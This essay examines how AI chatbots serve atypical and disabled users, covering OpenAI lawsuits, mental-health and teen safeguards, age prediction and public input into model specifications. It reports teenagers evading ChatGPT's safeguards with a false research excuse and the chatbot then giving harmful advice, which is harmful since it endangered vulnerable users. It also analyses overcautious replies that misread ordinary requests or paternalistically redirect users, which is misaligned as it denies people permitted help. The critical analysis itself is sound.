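A defendant found to have wronged someone must pay for the full injury, even if a healthier person would have suffered less. Lawyers call this taking the victim as found, or the eggshell skull rule. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (1891), a Wisconsin schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate in the shin. The classmate had an earlier injury and lost the use of his leg. The court held the boy who kicked him responsible for all the harm, whether or not he could have foreseen it.

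Under this rule, defendants must accept the vulnerability of the person they harm, which helps the man with bipolar disorder. If he proves that a defect in ChatGPT worsened his illness, OpenAI can't use the fact that most users would have been fine to pay him less. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are also a poor reason to reduce an award under the rule, but OpenAI can still cite them as evidence that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

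But the company would owe the man only for the harm ChatGPT added. If he spent ten weeks in the hospital and would have spent two there without ChatGPT, he could claim for eight. Nobody can observe those two weeks, though, because a court can't rerun his manic episode with a different chatbot the way a tester can play the same recording to two dictation programs.

The rule also doesn't decide whether the defendant did anything wrong. The Wisconsin boy would have been wrong to kick even a healthy classmate in class, but a chatbot's agreeable reply may be harmless to nearly everyone. Before the rule can help the man with bipolar disorder, he has to show that the chatbot's design or warnings were inadequate, or that the defendant didn't take reasonable care.

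### The states' complaints

State attorneys general have mostly avoided this problem by suing over what OpenAI told the public. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share counsel and that their complaints have long passages in common. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide.

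Florida sued OpenAI in June, and the state attorney general's office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. California's attorney general sued the company in November over deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

To prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead their audience. It generally doesn't need to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that the user was blameless. When a company aims a message at children or terminally ill people, the US Federal Trade Commission considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Many states follow federal practice. This approach is more favorable to atypical users than the consumer-expectation test, because the standard changes with the audience.

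A deception claim is less useful for getting the product changed, because a company can stop deceiving people by promising less. If OpenAI told everyone that ChatGPT might worsen delusions, it would answer part of the states' complaint without making ChatGPT any safer for the man with bipolar disorder.

The states also contend the harms were foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The states' allegations may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media has said some of that version's protections don't work as intended. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

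### Acute illness

The social model fits these cases less well than it fits dictation. The man who stammers knows what he wants to say, and a better program lets him say it. A man in a manic episode may want a chatbot to confirm his delusions, and a chatbot that does so may make him worse.

UPIAS held that disabled people should describe their own problems. That principle is also a good one for people with bipolar disorder, who are well much of the time and may know better than any developer what helps them. But it doesn't settle whose judgment to follow during an episode, when the illness may have changed what they want. A court or regulator can reasonably demand that a chatbot not make the illness worse, though even a perfect chatbot would not remove it.

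Protecting one person can also mean excluding another. The woman who sued over her ex-boyfriend's account said she was in immediate danger from him. He had recently left a mental health facility, and she expected him to use ChatGPT to plan threats. The locked account was a safeguard for her, but it was also a barrier that other people put up against him, partly because of his mental state. The social model helps identify that barrier, but the judge still needed some other basis, such as the risk to her, for deciding whether to keep it.

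### Users who evade safeguards

Like Adam, Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, reportedly gave a chatbot a false reason for his questions. He got past ChatGPT's safeguards by claiming that he was doing research, according to *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry, which an AI system summarized, still concludes that the chatbot's failure "directly contributed to his death".

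One way to assess such cases is to apply the test for abnormal use of a medical device, which is whether any further reasonable change could control what the user did. The developer can probably do more if a one-sentence excuse defeats a safeguard, but there may be little left to do if someone splits a request into harmless-looking questions and asks them from several accounts. Adam's case seems closer to the one-sentence excuse, if his parents' account is accurate. The system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide, which was good reason to doubt that he was only building a character.

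Stronger safeguards can obstruct honest users. Suppose 10,000 people a week ask ChatGPT about suicide for a novel, and 20 of them are using the novel as an excuse (these numbers are invented). Refusing all of them would obstruct 9,980 writers. Checking each request against the user's earlier messages would obstruct far fewer, but it would miss people using the excuse who had turned memory off or opened a new account.

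Even if a jury decided that Adam was partly at fault for evading the safeguards, OpenAI would still have the duty to fix them. The principle of least-cost avoidance puts that duty on the company because it can change the safeguards for every user at once, while a suicidal 16-year-old is among the people least likely to make them work.

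## What does it take to adapt the system instead of the user?

A developer who accepts the duty to fix a failure still has to choose how. If a dictation program stops listening after a second and a half of silence, its developer could adapt it to a man who stammers in four ways:

| Approach | In the dictation program | Who does the work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the default | Wait three seconds for everyone | The developer | Fluent speakers wait longer too |
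| Let users configure it | Offer a setting for the silence limit | The user, who has to find it | Many people never open the settings |
| Infer who the user is | Measure his pauses and adjust | The program | It can guess wrong, and it has to analyze his speech |
| Ask the user to disclose | Ask at setup whether he stammers | The user, once | The answer is sensitive, and may lead to stereotyped treatment |

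In 2011, Jacob Wobbrock, who studies how people use computers, and his colleagues proposed a general principle for such cases, called ability-based design. *AdaptType* (2026), a study of typing in virtual reality, summarizes the principle as making the system responsible for adapting to the user's abilities. *Towards softerware* (2025) points out that when a system doesn't adapt, people who don't fit its original design have to buy an assistive device, learn an extra skill, hack the system or wait for a fix. Ability-based design is close to the social model written as an engineering rule, except that it starts from what a person can do rather than from barriers.

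Early examples include phone keyboards that adjust when the user is walking, and SUPPLE, a program that fitted interfaces to a person's movement and vision. SUPPLE needed carefully structured information about the interface. Generative AI can work with messier material, and could rebuild an amateur seller's web page for a blind shopper. But *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) warns that a rebuilt page could score 100 on an automatic accessibility check and still be worse than the original if it left out 30% of the product details, which the shopper might never know were missing.

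### Curb cuts and other accommodations

A curb cut is the short slope where a sidewalk meets the road. Cities built them for wheelchair users, but they also help people with strollers and luggage. Angela Glover Blackwell wrote about this "curb-cut effect" in a 2017 article, according to UTMB's *Day 8 the curb cut effect* (2024). Similarly, captions were meant for deaf viewers, but studies suggest that 60–80% of people regularly watch videos with them on.

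If every accommodation worked like this, developers could simply change the default. In a LessWrong post, *Not every accommodation is a curb cut effect*, a user-experience researcher names five other patterns. The AI examples in this table are additions to the post:

| Effect | Example in the post | What happens to other people | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curb cut | Sloped curbs | They benefit too | A "finished" button, which also suits fluent speakers who stop to think |
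| Weighted blanket | Blankets that once cost almost $400 and later sold for $80 | They benefit, and their demand makes the product cheaper or better | Dictation, which also attracts people who can type |
| Orange in a box | Peeled fruit in plastic boxes | Each buyer benefits, but mass use may have a collective cost | Essay help that a dyslexic student needs and classmates use to avoid writing |
| Braille signage | Raised lettering on signs | They hardly notice | A setting that changes one user's answers |
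| Clapper | A switch that turns on the lights when someone claps | They think it is ridiculous | A chatbot that breaks "take a shower" into steps |
| Handicapped parking | Reserved spaces near an entrance | They lose something | A longer silence limit for everyone |

The researcher guesses that a reserved parking space makes another driver walk an extra 20 seconds and saves its user five minutes of painful limping. Counting only time, the space is worthwhile if one disabled driver uses it for every 15 others who have to walk farther.

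A longer silence limit could fail this test. Suppose it delays each fluent speaker by 30 seconds a day and spares each person who stammers five minutes. If one user in 100 stammers, that user gains 300 seconds while the other 99 lose a total of 2,970. But software, unlike a parking lot, can treat each user differently. If only the man's phone waits three seconds, nobody else loses anything, and the change has a Braille signage effect instead of a handicapped parking effect. The program must then identify that he needs the longer limit, which is why developers turn to the other three approaches.

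Separate settings don't help when people with conflicting needs have to use the same thing. The researcher describes a professor who had trouble absorbing written information and took all the words off his slides, which must have made them less useful to students who learn best from text. The same loudspeaker announcement can be too quiet for people with hearing loss and too loud for people who are sensitive to sound. An AI assistant that read a meeting summary aloud would help a blind participant but exclude a deaf one, unless it also displayed the text.

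Xiao and Holloway (2026), in *Channelling, Coordinating, Collaborating*, add that the arrangement that takes the least total effort may suit a group but constrain its disabled member. For instance, it may be quickest for one sighted colleague to describe every chart to a blind colleague, who then depends on that person for information. A default designed for the average user can likewise suit most users but constrain disabled ones.

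One commenter objected that the post largely ignored the downsides of accessibility work. A footbridge near the commenter's home had been rebuilt for wheelchair access, and pedestrians now had to walk three times as far to cross it. The commenter also complained that advocates ask every web developer to work around faults in screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. Fixing the screen readers would take far fewer people and only need to be done once.

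This argument from least-cost avoidance seems right for some faults, such as a screen reader that mispronounces words containing hidden hyphens. It works less well when only the author of a page has the missing information, such as why a picture is there. The commenter also expected blind users to press for the fix or switch to another screen reader, which gives the work back to them.

### OpenAI's changes for users in distress

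In October 2025, OpenAI combined a new default with inference. It changed the rules for all ChatGPT users and trained the model to recognize those who might be in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, rating the model's replies or giving advice. The company reported that unsatisfactory replies fell by 65–80%. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

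| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in unsatisfactory replies, real conversations | Fall according to clinicians | Score on automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The Decoder calculated in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* that 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people, and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The groups overlap, and OpenAI says its estimates may change significantly.

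To measure the improvement, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in each kind of conversation. It used the guides to teach the model, then estimated how often replies to real users fell short of them. The 65–80% figure compares the updated GPT-5 with the version from August 2025. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, using more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared directly.

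The automated scores need the most caution. Language models did the grading, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If a teacher collects the questions one student got wrong and gives them to an equally good student, the second student will probably score higher. Some of the rise from 27% to 92% may have the same cause, though the rise is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

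The clinicians' ratings are better evidence because people outside the training process could disagree with OpenAI's guides, though the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of replies. A 65% fall in bad replies could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate for real conversations. None of these measures records whether the person in distress found the reply helpful.

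### When protection gets in the way

OpenAI also changed the Model Spec. *AI craziness mitigation efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe, who explained that the section on self-harm now covers delusions and mania, and that a new section, "Respect real-world ties", is about people's connections to the wider world. Both sections are at root level, so users can't override them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for next-day flights to Iceland. The approved reply encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and doesn't provide any flights. For someone in a manic episode, this could prevent an expensive mistake. A musician who always writes this way would only have to search elsewhere or explain that this is normal for her. She can't override the rule, but her explanation can give the model evidence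 that it doesn't apply to her.

A second example is worse for atypical users. A user writes that they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI approves a reply that offers support and crisis resources, and marks one that names hardware stores as a violation. The message could well come from a suicidal person, but it could also come from someone who has to move out and needs to tie a mattress to a car, and who lists facts without explaining how they connect, as some autistic people and second-language writers do.

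OpenAI said it wanted the model to pay closer attention to indirect signals of suicide risk. This safeguard is for people who hide or hint at what they mean, but it can be a barrier for people who phrase ordinary things oddly, because it makes the model more likely to misread them. For example, a man writing in his third language might say he wants to "finish myself" tonight when he means he wants to finish his essay.

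Errors like these are hard to avoid when the model screens for something rare. Take a million users, 700 of whom (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and 9,993 by mistake, so 94% of those it flags will show no such signs. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own measurements, and accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases. Its published results cover conversations that show signs of distress, so they don't measure how often the model treats a calm user as distressed.

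Sam Altman had acknowledged this kind of drawback two weeks earlier, in a post quoted by HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards*, writing that earlier restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems".

Protecting users can also be paternalistic. When a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people, OpenAI wants the model to be kind but to encourage human connection. This may help someone who has stopped seeing friends, but an autistic person who finds typed conversation easier may have heard the same advice all their life. Xiao and Holloway warn that an AI system may repeat the paternalism that disability scholars have criticized in older assistive technology unless people can contest the system's role.

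One way to reduce this problem is to let people choose their protection in advance. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* mentions safety settings for adults who want additional support. A woman with bipolar disorder could go further and, while she is well, instruct the model to suggest calling her sister whenever she mentions two nights without sleep. During an episode, the model would then follow the judgment she made when she was well. But this only protects people who know they are at risk, and many of those who develop delusions for the first time won't know that.

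### Guessing who is under 18

OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec in December 2025, for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: putting teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, encouraging offline support, treating teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and being transparent. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of the principles.

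Since many teenagers don't give their real age, OpenAI also predicts it. When the company is unsure, it uses the under-18 version and lets adults prove their age. It therefore assumes that an uncertain case is a vulnerable user rather than the usual average one.

The prediction uses signals such as the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long they have had the account, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. The system may move an adult into the teen version after months of ordinary use, even if they gave a date of birth when they signed up. Since August 2026 that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. It limits graphic violence and romantic roleplay, among other things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a feature that can redirect users who seem to be taking a shortcut on homework to a step-by-step study mode.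 The teen version also reminds users to take breaks more often, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

Adults soon complained of being stuck in the teen version, and some objected to giving more personal details to get out, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. OpenAI says its predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rate for adults on its help page. To use invented numbers, if the system misclassified 1% of 700 million adults, 7 million would be in the wrong version.

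The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that would be 12 million people. OpenAI could reduce this number by requiring stronger evidence before treating someone as an adult, but the system would then mistake more adults for minors.

This system may be more likely to misclassify some disabled adults as teenagers. For example, an adult with an intellectual disability might ask for simple explanations of school subjects. This is a guess based on the list of signals. If it is right, the mistake could hurt more than the restrictions themselves, because others often treat people with intellectual disabilities as children.

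An adult misclassified as a teen can accept the teen version or verify their age with Persona, an outside company that may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI doesn't receive them. Still, a user who has told OpenAI nothing about their age may have to give Persona their government ID because OpenAI guessed their age wrong. Verification isn't available for every account, and taking a live selfie may be difficult for someone who is blind or has a tremor.

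*Towards softerware* raises the same concern about adaptive systems generally. They may monitor a person's body, movements, history or surroundings to adapt, and the person may not know what the system has concluded. The developer could ask the person instead of monitoring them.

### Disclosing a diagnosis

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied what happens when users tell a model that they are autistic. They collected 12 stereotypes about autism and wrote everyday dilemmas to match, each with two possible decisions. In one dilemma, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. Six models produced variations on these dilemmas and then gave advice, with 345,000 answers in total.

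The researchers first checked that each dilemma was relevant to its stereotype by comparing the advice given to users who said they had the trait with the advice given to users who said the opposite. They then made the same comparison between users who mentioned autism and users who didn't. If mentioning autism changed the advice in the same direction as claiming the trait, the model was treating the user as though the stereotype were true.

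Most of the models gave advice that fit four stereotypes: that autistic people are introverted, dangerous, obsessive and uninterested in romance. They more often advised autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontations and new experiences, and not pursue relationships.

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic people, who disagreed about whether this was bad. Some found the advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing or worried that it would discourage vulnerable people from meeting their social needs. Both reactions are reasonable. The same advice to stay home could relieve someone who dreads the drinks and discourage someone who was hoping to make a friend, and the model can't tell from the word "autistic" which of them is asking.

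A user can also say what they want the model to do. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* compared the two methods using invented profiles of people with ADHD, autism, dyslexia, or both autism and ADHD. Each profile gave the person's diagnosis and preferences. In a third condition, the researchers added explicit instructions, including one not to recommend imitating neurotypical people. Language models then scored the replies from 0 to 4 for how strongly they encouraged masking:

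| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone hardly affected the advice to mask, but it reduced the use of words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" by more than 75%. Explicit instructions to avoid masking advice worked only partly, reducing it by 44% for Claude and 36% for GPT-5. Replies also became about 22% longer, which may not suit someone who finds reading tiring.

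The two studies used different models and questions, and the second involved no real users. Together they still suggest that telling a model about a diagnosis can change its answers in ways the user didn't ask for, without making the changes they need. A user is probably better off writing "I want to go, but loud bars exhaust me", which also reveals less sensitive information than "I'm autistic". But the user then has to work out what to ask for.

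### The work that remains with the user

Many people already adapt the system themselves. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* cites a study of 61 Reddit communities in which neurodivergent users found ChatGPT-like systems too neurotypical by default and wrote their own standing instructions to get around this. Hall and colleagues found, among job seekers, that writing such instructions is harder for people who know less about AI.

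*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* reports that autistic people also use ChatGPT to translate in both directions between their own way of communicating and other people's. This makes translating easier, but the autistic person still does it, and their colleagues can go on writing as before.

Deaf and hard-of-hearing people described something similar in *EvolveCaptions* (2025), a study of live captioning. They slowed down, over-articulated or avoided certain words so that ordinary captioning tools would recognize their speech. In ability-based design, the system would adapt to them instead. The study's own system learned from recordings and corrections, and participants said it let them speak more naturally over time. But they had to help with the recording and correcting, and they put in the effort when they expected it to help them later.

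Ordinary tests can miss this effort or even reward it. If a deaf speaker avoids every word the program gets wrong, the program's error rate falls. *The Three Praxes Framework* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on the social side of accessibility and found that researchers often judge tools meant to challenge existing systems by how well they help people conform. A tester could instead measure how often users rephrase themselves, how many corrections they make and how long setup takes.

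Suppose the man who stammers has to record 300 phrases for a program to learn his speech. At ten seconds each, that takes him 50 minutes. If the program then saves him 30 seconds a day, he will need 100 days to recover that time. If the developer replaces the speech model after two months and the man has to record the phrases again, he will have spent more time adapting to the program than it has saved him.

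## What has public input changed in AI specifications?

Developers could save users some of this work by asking people how a model should behave before training it. Two companies have tried this with about 1,000 people each. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained an experimental model on rules Americans had voted for. In 2025 OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to judge possible chatbot answers.

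Both are examples of participatory specification-writing, in which people outside the developer help decide what the specification says. This can give the public a better reason to accept the rules (legitimacy) without changing any of them, or change the text without changing what the model does. Legitimacy, changes to the text, and changes in the model's behavior therefore each need separate evidence.

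### How OpenAI turned rankings into proposals

OpenAI began with pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), early results "directly informed some modifications" to the Model Spec. The company didn't identify these changes and conceded that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

It gave a fuller account of its next study in August 2025. As OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes it, the process went roughly like this:

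1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people, a third of them living in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.
2. It selected prompts for which the best answer is a matter of opinion and prepared four answers to each. Three covered a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.
3. Each participant ranked the answers to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.
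4. A reasoning model, which OpenAI called the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.
5. OpenAI turned disagreements between the participants and the ranker into proposed changes. A researcher wrote some of the proposals and a model wrote others.
6. Staff reviewed the proposals and adopted, deferred or rejected them.

On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

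If the 80% refers to pairs of answers, it is fairly high, since two random rankings would agree on 50%. It suggests that participants mostly liked the answers that the Model Spec favors. But OpenAI points out that the ranker had earlier been trained on human preference data. Its agreement with participants may be partly due to that training rather than to the Model Spec. The 80% could also hide a small group that mostly disagreed, as average scores in evaluations can.

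Researcher-written and automated proposals had different weaknesses. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize indirect suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI also worried that people would find an automated process harder to understand, and therefore less legitimate. But a researcher can't read everything if there are many more participants.

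### What OpenAI adopted and rejected

One adopted change concerned political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording before and after. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that the rule applies whatever the topic, politician or party. The new wording appears in the October 27 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so the study changed the document.

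The change is modest. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted what the document already intended, from changes of principle, and this was a clarification.

Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to individuals. OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. In an example in the October text, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for a candidate and asks the model to change his mind. The model may offer general arguments for the other candidate and information relevant to his interests, but it must decline to tailor its persuasion to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

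A large share of participants supported letting consenting adults generate erotica. OpenAI said this matched what it already intended but deferred the change until after more research and product work. The October text still restricted erotica. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out that final authority stayed with the company rather than the people it surveyed.

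OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political targeting. Participants judged one answer at a time, and the danger comes from millions of such answers. But the same argument makes the 80% agreement less reassuring, because participants didn't consider the wider effects of the answers they liked either.

OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt a change the higher it came in the hierarchy of instructions. It did clarify the political rule, which is at the highest level, root, but a new principle at that level would presumably be harder to get adopted. The assumption that users resemble an average, reasonable human being is in a section labeled root, and participants had little chance to object to it because they judged sample answers instead of reading the whole document. They would see a message like "Album photos Ann" only if OpenAI chose it as a prompt.

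OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final changes were what they had meant. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback, and that any employee could propose others. Staff from several departments approve the final text.

In that post, OpenAI also said that it usually writes the document up to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training may lag behind. The new sentence about political content therefore shows only that the text changed. Finding out whether the models' behavior changed too would require testing models trained before and after the change, which the August study did not do.

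### A constitution written by 1,002 Americans

Anthropic's experiment went as far as training a model, using a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace some of the human ratings used in RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the opaque choices of paid raters.

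Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked the public to write an AI constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not include race because of limits in the survey company's data. Participants had to have read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had produced more spam.

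Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and required participants to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive comments and irrelevant proposals, the researchers had 275 statements. They selected those with enough support, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to a model, producing 75 principles.

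About half the ideas also appeared in the constitution that Anthropic used for Claude at the time. Some of the differences matter for atypical users:

| Subject | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | Be understanding of, adaptable, accessible and flexible to people with disabilities | General principles against discrimination |
| Unclear questions | Ask for clarification | No similar principle |
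| Plain language | Be easy to understand, clear and concise | No similar principle |
| Assumptions about the user | No similar principle | Make as few unsupported assumptions as possible |

The first row shows the clearest case of the public adding something for disabled people that a developer had left out. The researchers combined three submitted statements to write it. None of the 21 starting statements mentioned disability, so the idea came from participants. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, reported that the company had added a principle from this research to encourage respect for disability rights.

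The second row would help the woman who types "Album photos Ann", since it instructs the model to ask what she means instead of assuming she means what most people would. But the public constitution had no equivalent of Anthropic's principle against unsupported assumptions, which could discourage a model from deciding that someone who leaves out words needs simpler answers.

### What changed in the model

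Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds. Any difference between the models is therefore probably due to the constitution, which makes the experiment a much stronger way to study behavior than OpenAI's survey.

The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness. Its lead of 22 Elo points corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons and was barely statistically significant.

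The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of a test called BBQ, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer. For example, a question might mention a blind applicant and a sighted applicant, then ask which was bad at the job. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so a model that chooses the blind applicant is relying on a stereotype.

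Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the result for disability. But the public constitution also contains several principles about being objective and sticking to facts, which could make a model more willing to say "nobody can tell" about any group. That would fit the improvement on all nine dimensions. The researchers could separate the two explanations by training a third model without the disability principle. They could also repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance.

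BBQ also measures how a model treats disabled people mentioned in its questions, not how well the model serves disabled users. A model could avoid stereotyping the blind applicant and still give a blind user a false description of a picture. The result is good evidence that the model stereotypes less, but not that it became more accessible.

One conversation comes closer to that. When the researchers wrote that the weather was "really squirbly today", the public model said it didn't know the word and asked them to rephrase, as the clarification principle should lead it to do. The other model said it didn't know the word or the weather, and asked nothing. But the researchers had written their prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the example doesn't show how often the public model would ask. The public model also asked an open question, which a person with aphasia may find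 hard to answer.

In another test, the public model reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than Anthropic's version did, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles on impartiality. Participants evidently didn't want a model that talked like them, so how closely a model resembles its public is a poor measure of whether it follows that public's rules.

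The researchers did not directly measure whether the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. If training used all 75 principles equally, the disability principle would decide only about one comparison in 75, and the model might learn little from it. The researchers also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, such as when a concise answer would leave out something a disabled user needs.

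### What a sample of 1,000 can detect

Both studies were large enough to estimate the views of the population they sampled, at least if the sampling was fair. With 1,000 random people, the margin of error on a yes/no question is about 3 percentage points. It is much larger for small groups. If 1% of the population has aphasia (a round number for illustration), about 10 people in the sample will have it. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is then

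1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.31

or 31 percentage points. If five of the ten say that they want the model to ask more questions, the true share among people with aphasia could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

A group that makes up 0.1% of the population will supply one person on average, but the chance that the sample includes nobody from it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

or 37%. The woman who moves her wheelchair backwards probably belongs to a far smaller group than that.

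In practice, the numbers are likely to be worse. Someone with aphasia may find it exhausting to compare four long answers and explain a ranking, even in their first language. Anthropic's participants also voted on only about 38 of the 275 statements each, so ten people with aphasia would together have cast one or two votes on a typical statement.

Disabled people as a whole, however, are a sizable group. In the Welsh Government's survey, about 27% of people had an impairment and faced barriers. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 270 such people, enough to estimate their answers to within 6 percentage points. Either company could have learned whether disabled participants wanted something different from everyone else if it had asked participants whether they were disabled.

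Huang and colleagues did not analyze votes by demographic group because they wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming to speak for any group. They acknowledged that such an analysis could help make sure marginalized people were represented. A single result for all disabled people would also combine needs that can conflict, such as those of blind and deaf users.

Increasing the size of a general survey is an expensive way to reach small groups. To measure the views of people with aphasia to within 5 percentage points, a developer would need to survey about 385 of them. If they make up 1% of the population, a general survey would need about 38,500 randomly chosen people to include that many. The developer would do better to recruit people with aphasia directly.

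### Why consensus filters out rare requests

Even if a sample includes people with unusual needs, the rule for choosing statements may leave out their requests. OpenAI's August study focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule.

That description is only partly right, because Huang and colleagues used a stricter measure called group-aware consensus. Software first sorted participants into groups whose members voted alike. It found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree, then multiplied the shares together:

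Group-aware consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

The score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

In an invented example, two statements each have about 87% support overall, in a sample where group A has 65% of the participants. Both groups support the first statement equally, so it scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76 and passes. The second is supported by 97% of group A but only 68% of group B, so it scores 0.97 × 0.68 = 0.66 and fails. A simple majority vote would have accepted both. This measure prevents a large group from imposing a rule that many people in the smaller group reject.

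Everyone with aphasia might agree with the request "If I leave out words, show me two readings to choose from," but only 30% of the other participants might, with most of the rest passing because they have never needed this. The score would be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, far below the cut-off. A pass counts against a statement just as a disagreement does, so a request can fail because most voters don't know why anyone would make it.

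Treating people with aphasia as a third group wouldn't solve this. Even if all of them supported the rule, the researchers would multiply its score of 0.09 by 1, leaving it unchanged. But if only 20% of them supported a popular rule, the researchers would multiply its score by 0.2, and it would fail. Group-aware consensus therefore lets a recognized group block a rule that harms it, but doesn't help the group get a rule it needs.

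The software would not have treated ten people with aphasia as a group anyway, because it sorted people by their votes, and someone with aphasia may vote like everyone else on kindness, honesty and free speech. Even if all ten were in the smaller group and opposed a rule that everyone else there supported, they would lower that group's agreement by only about 3 percentage points.

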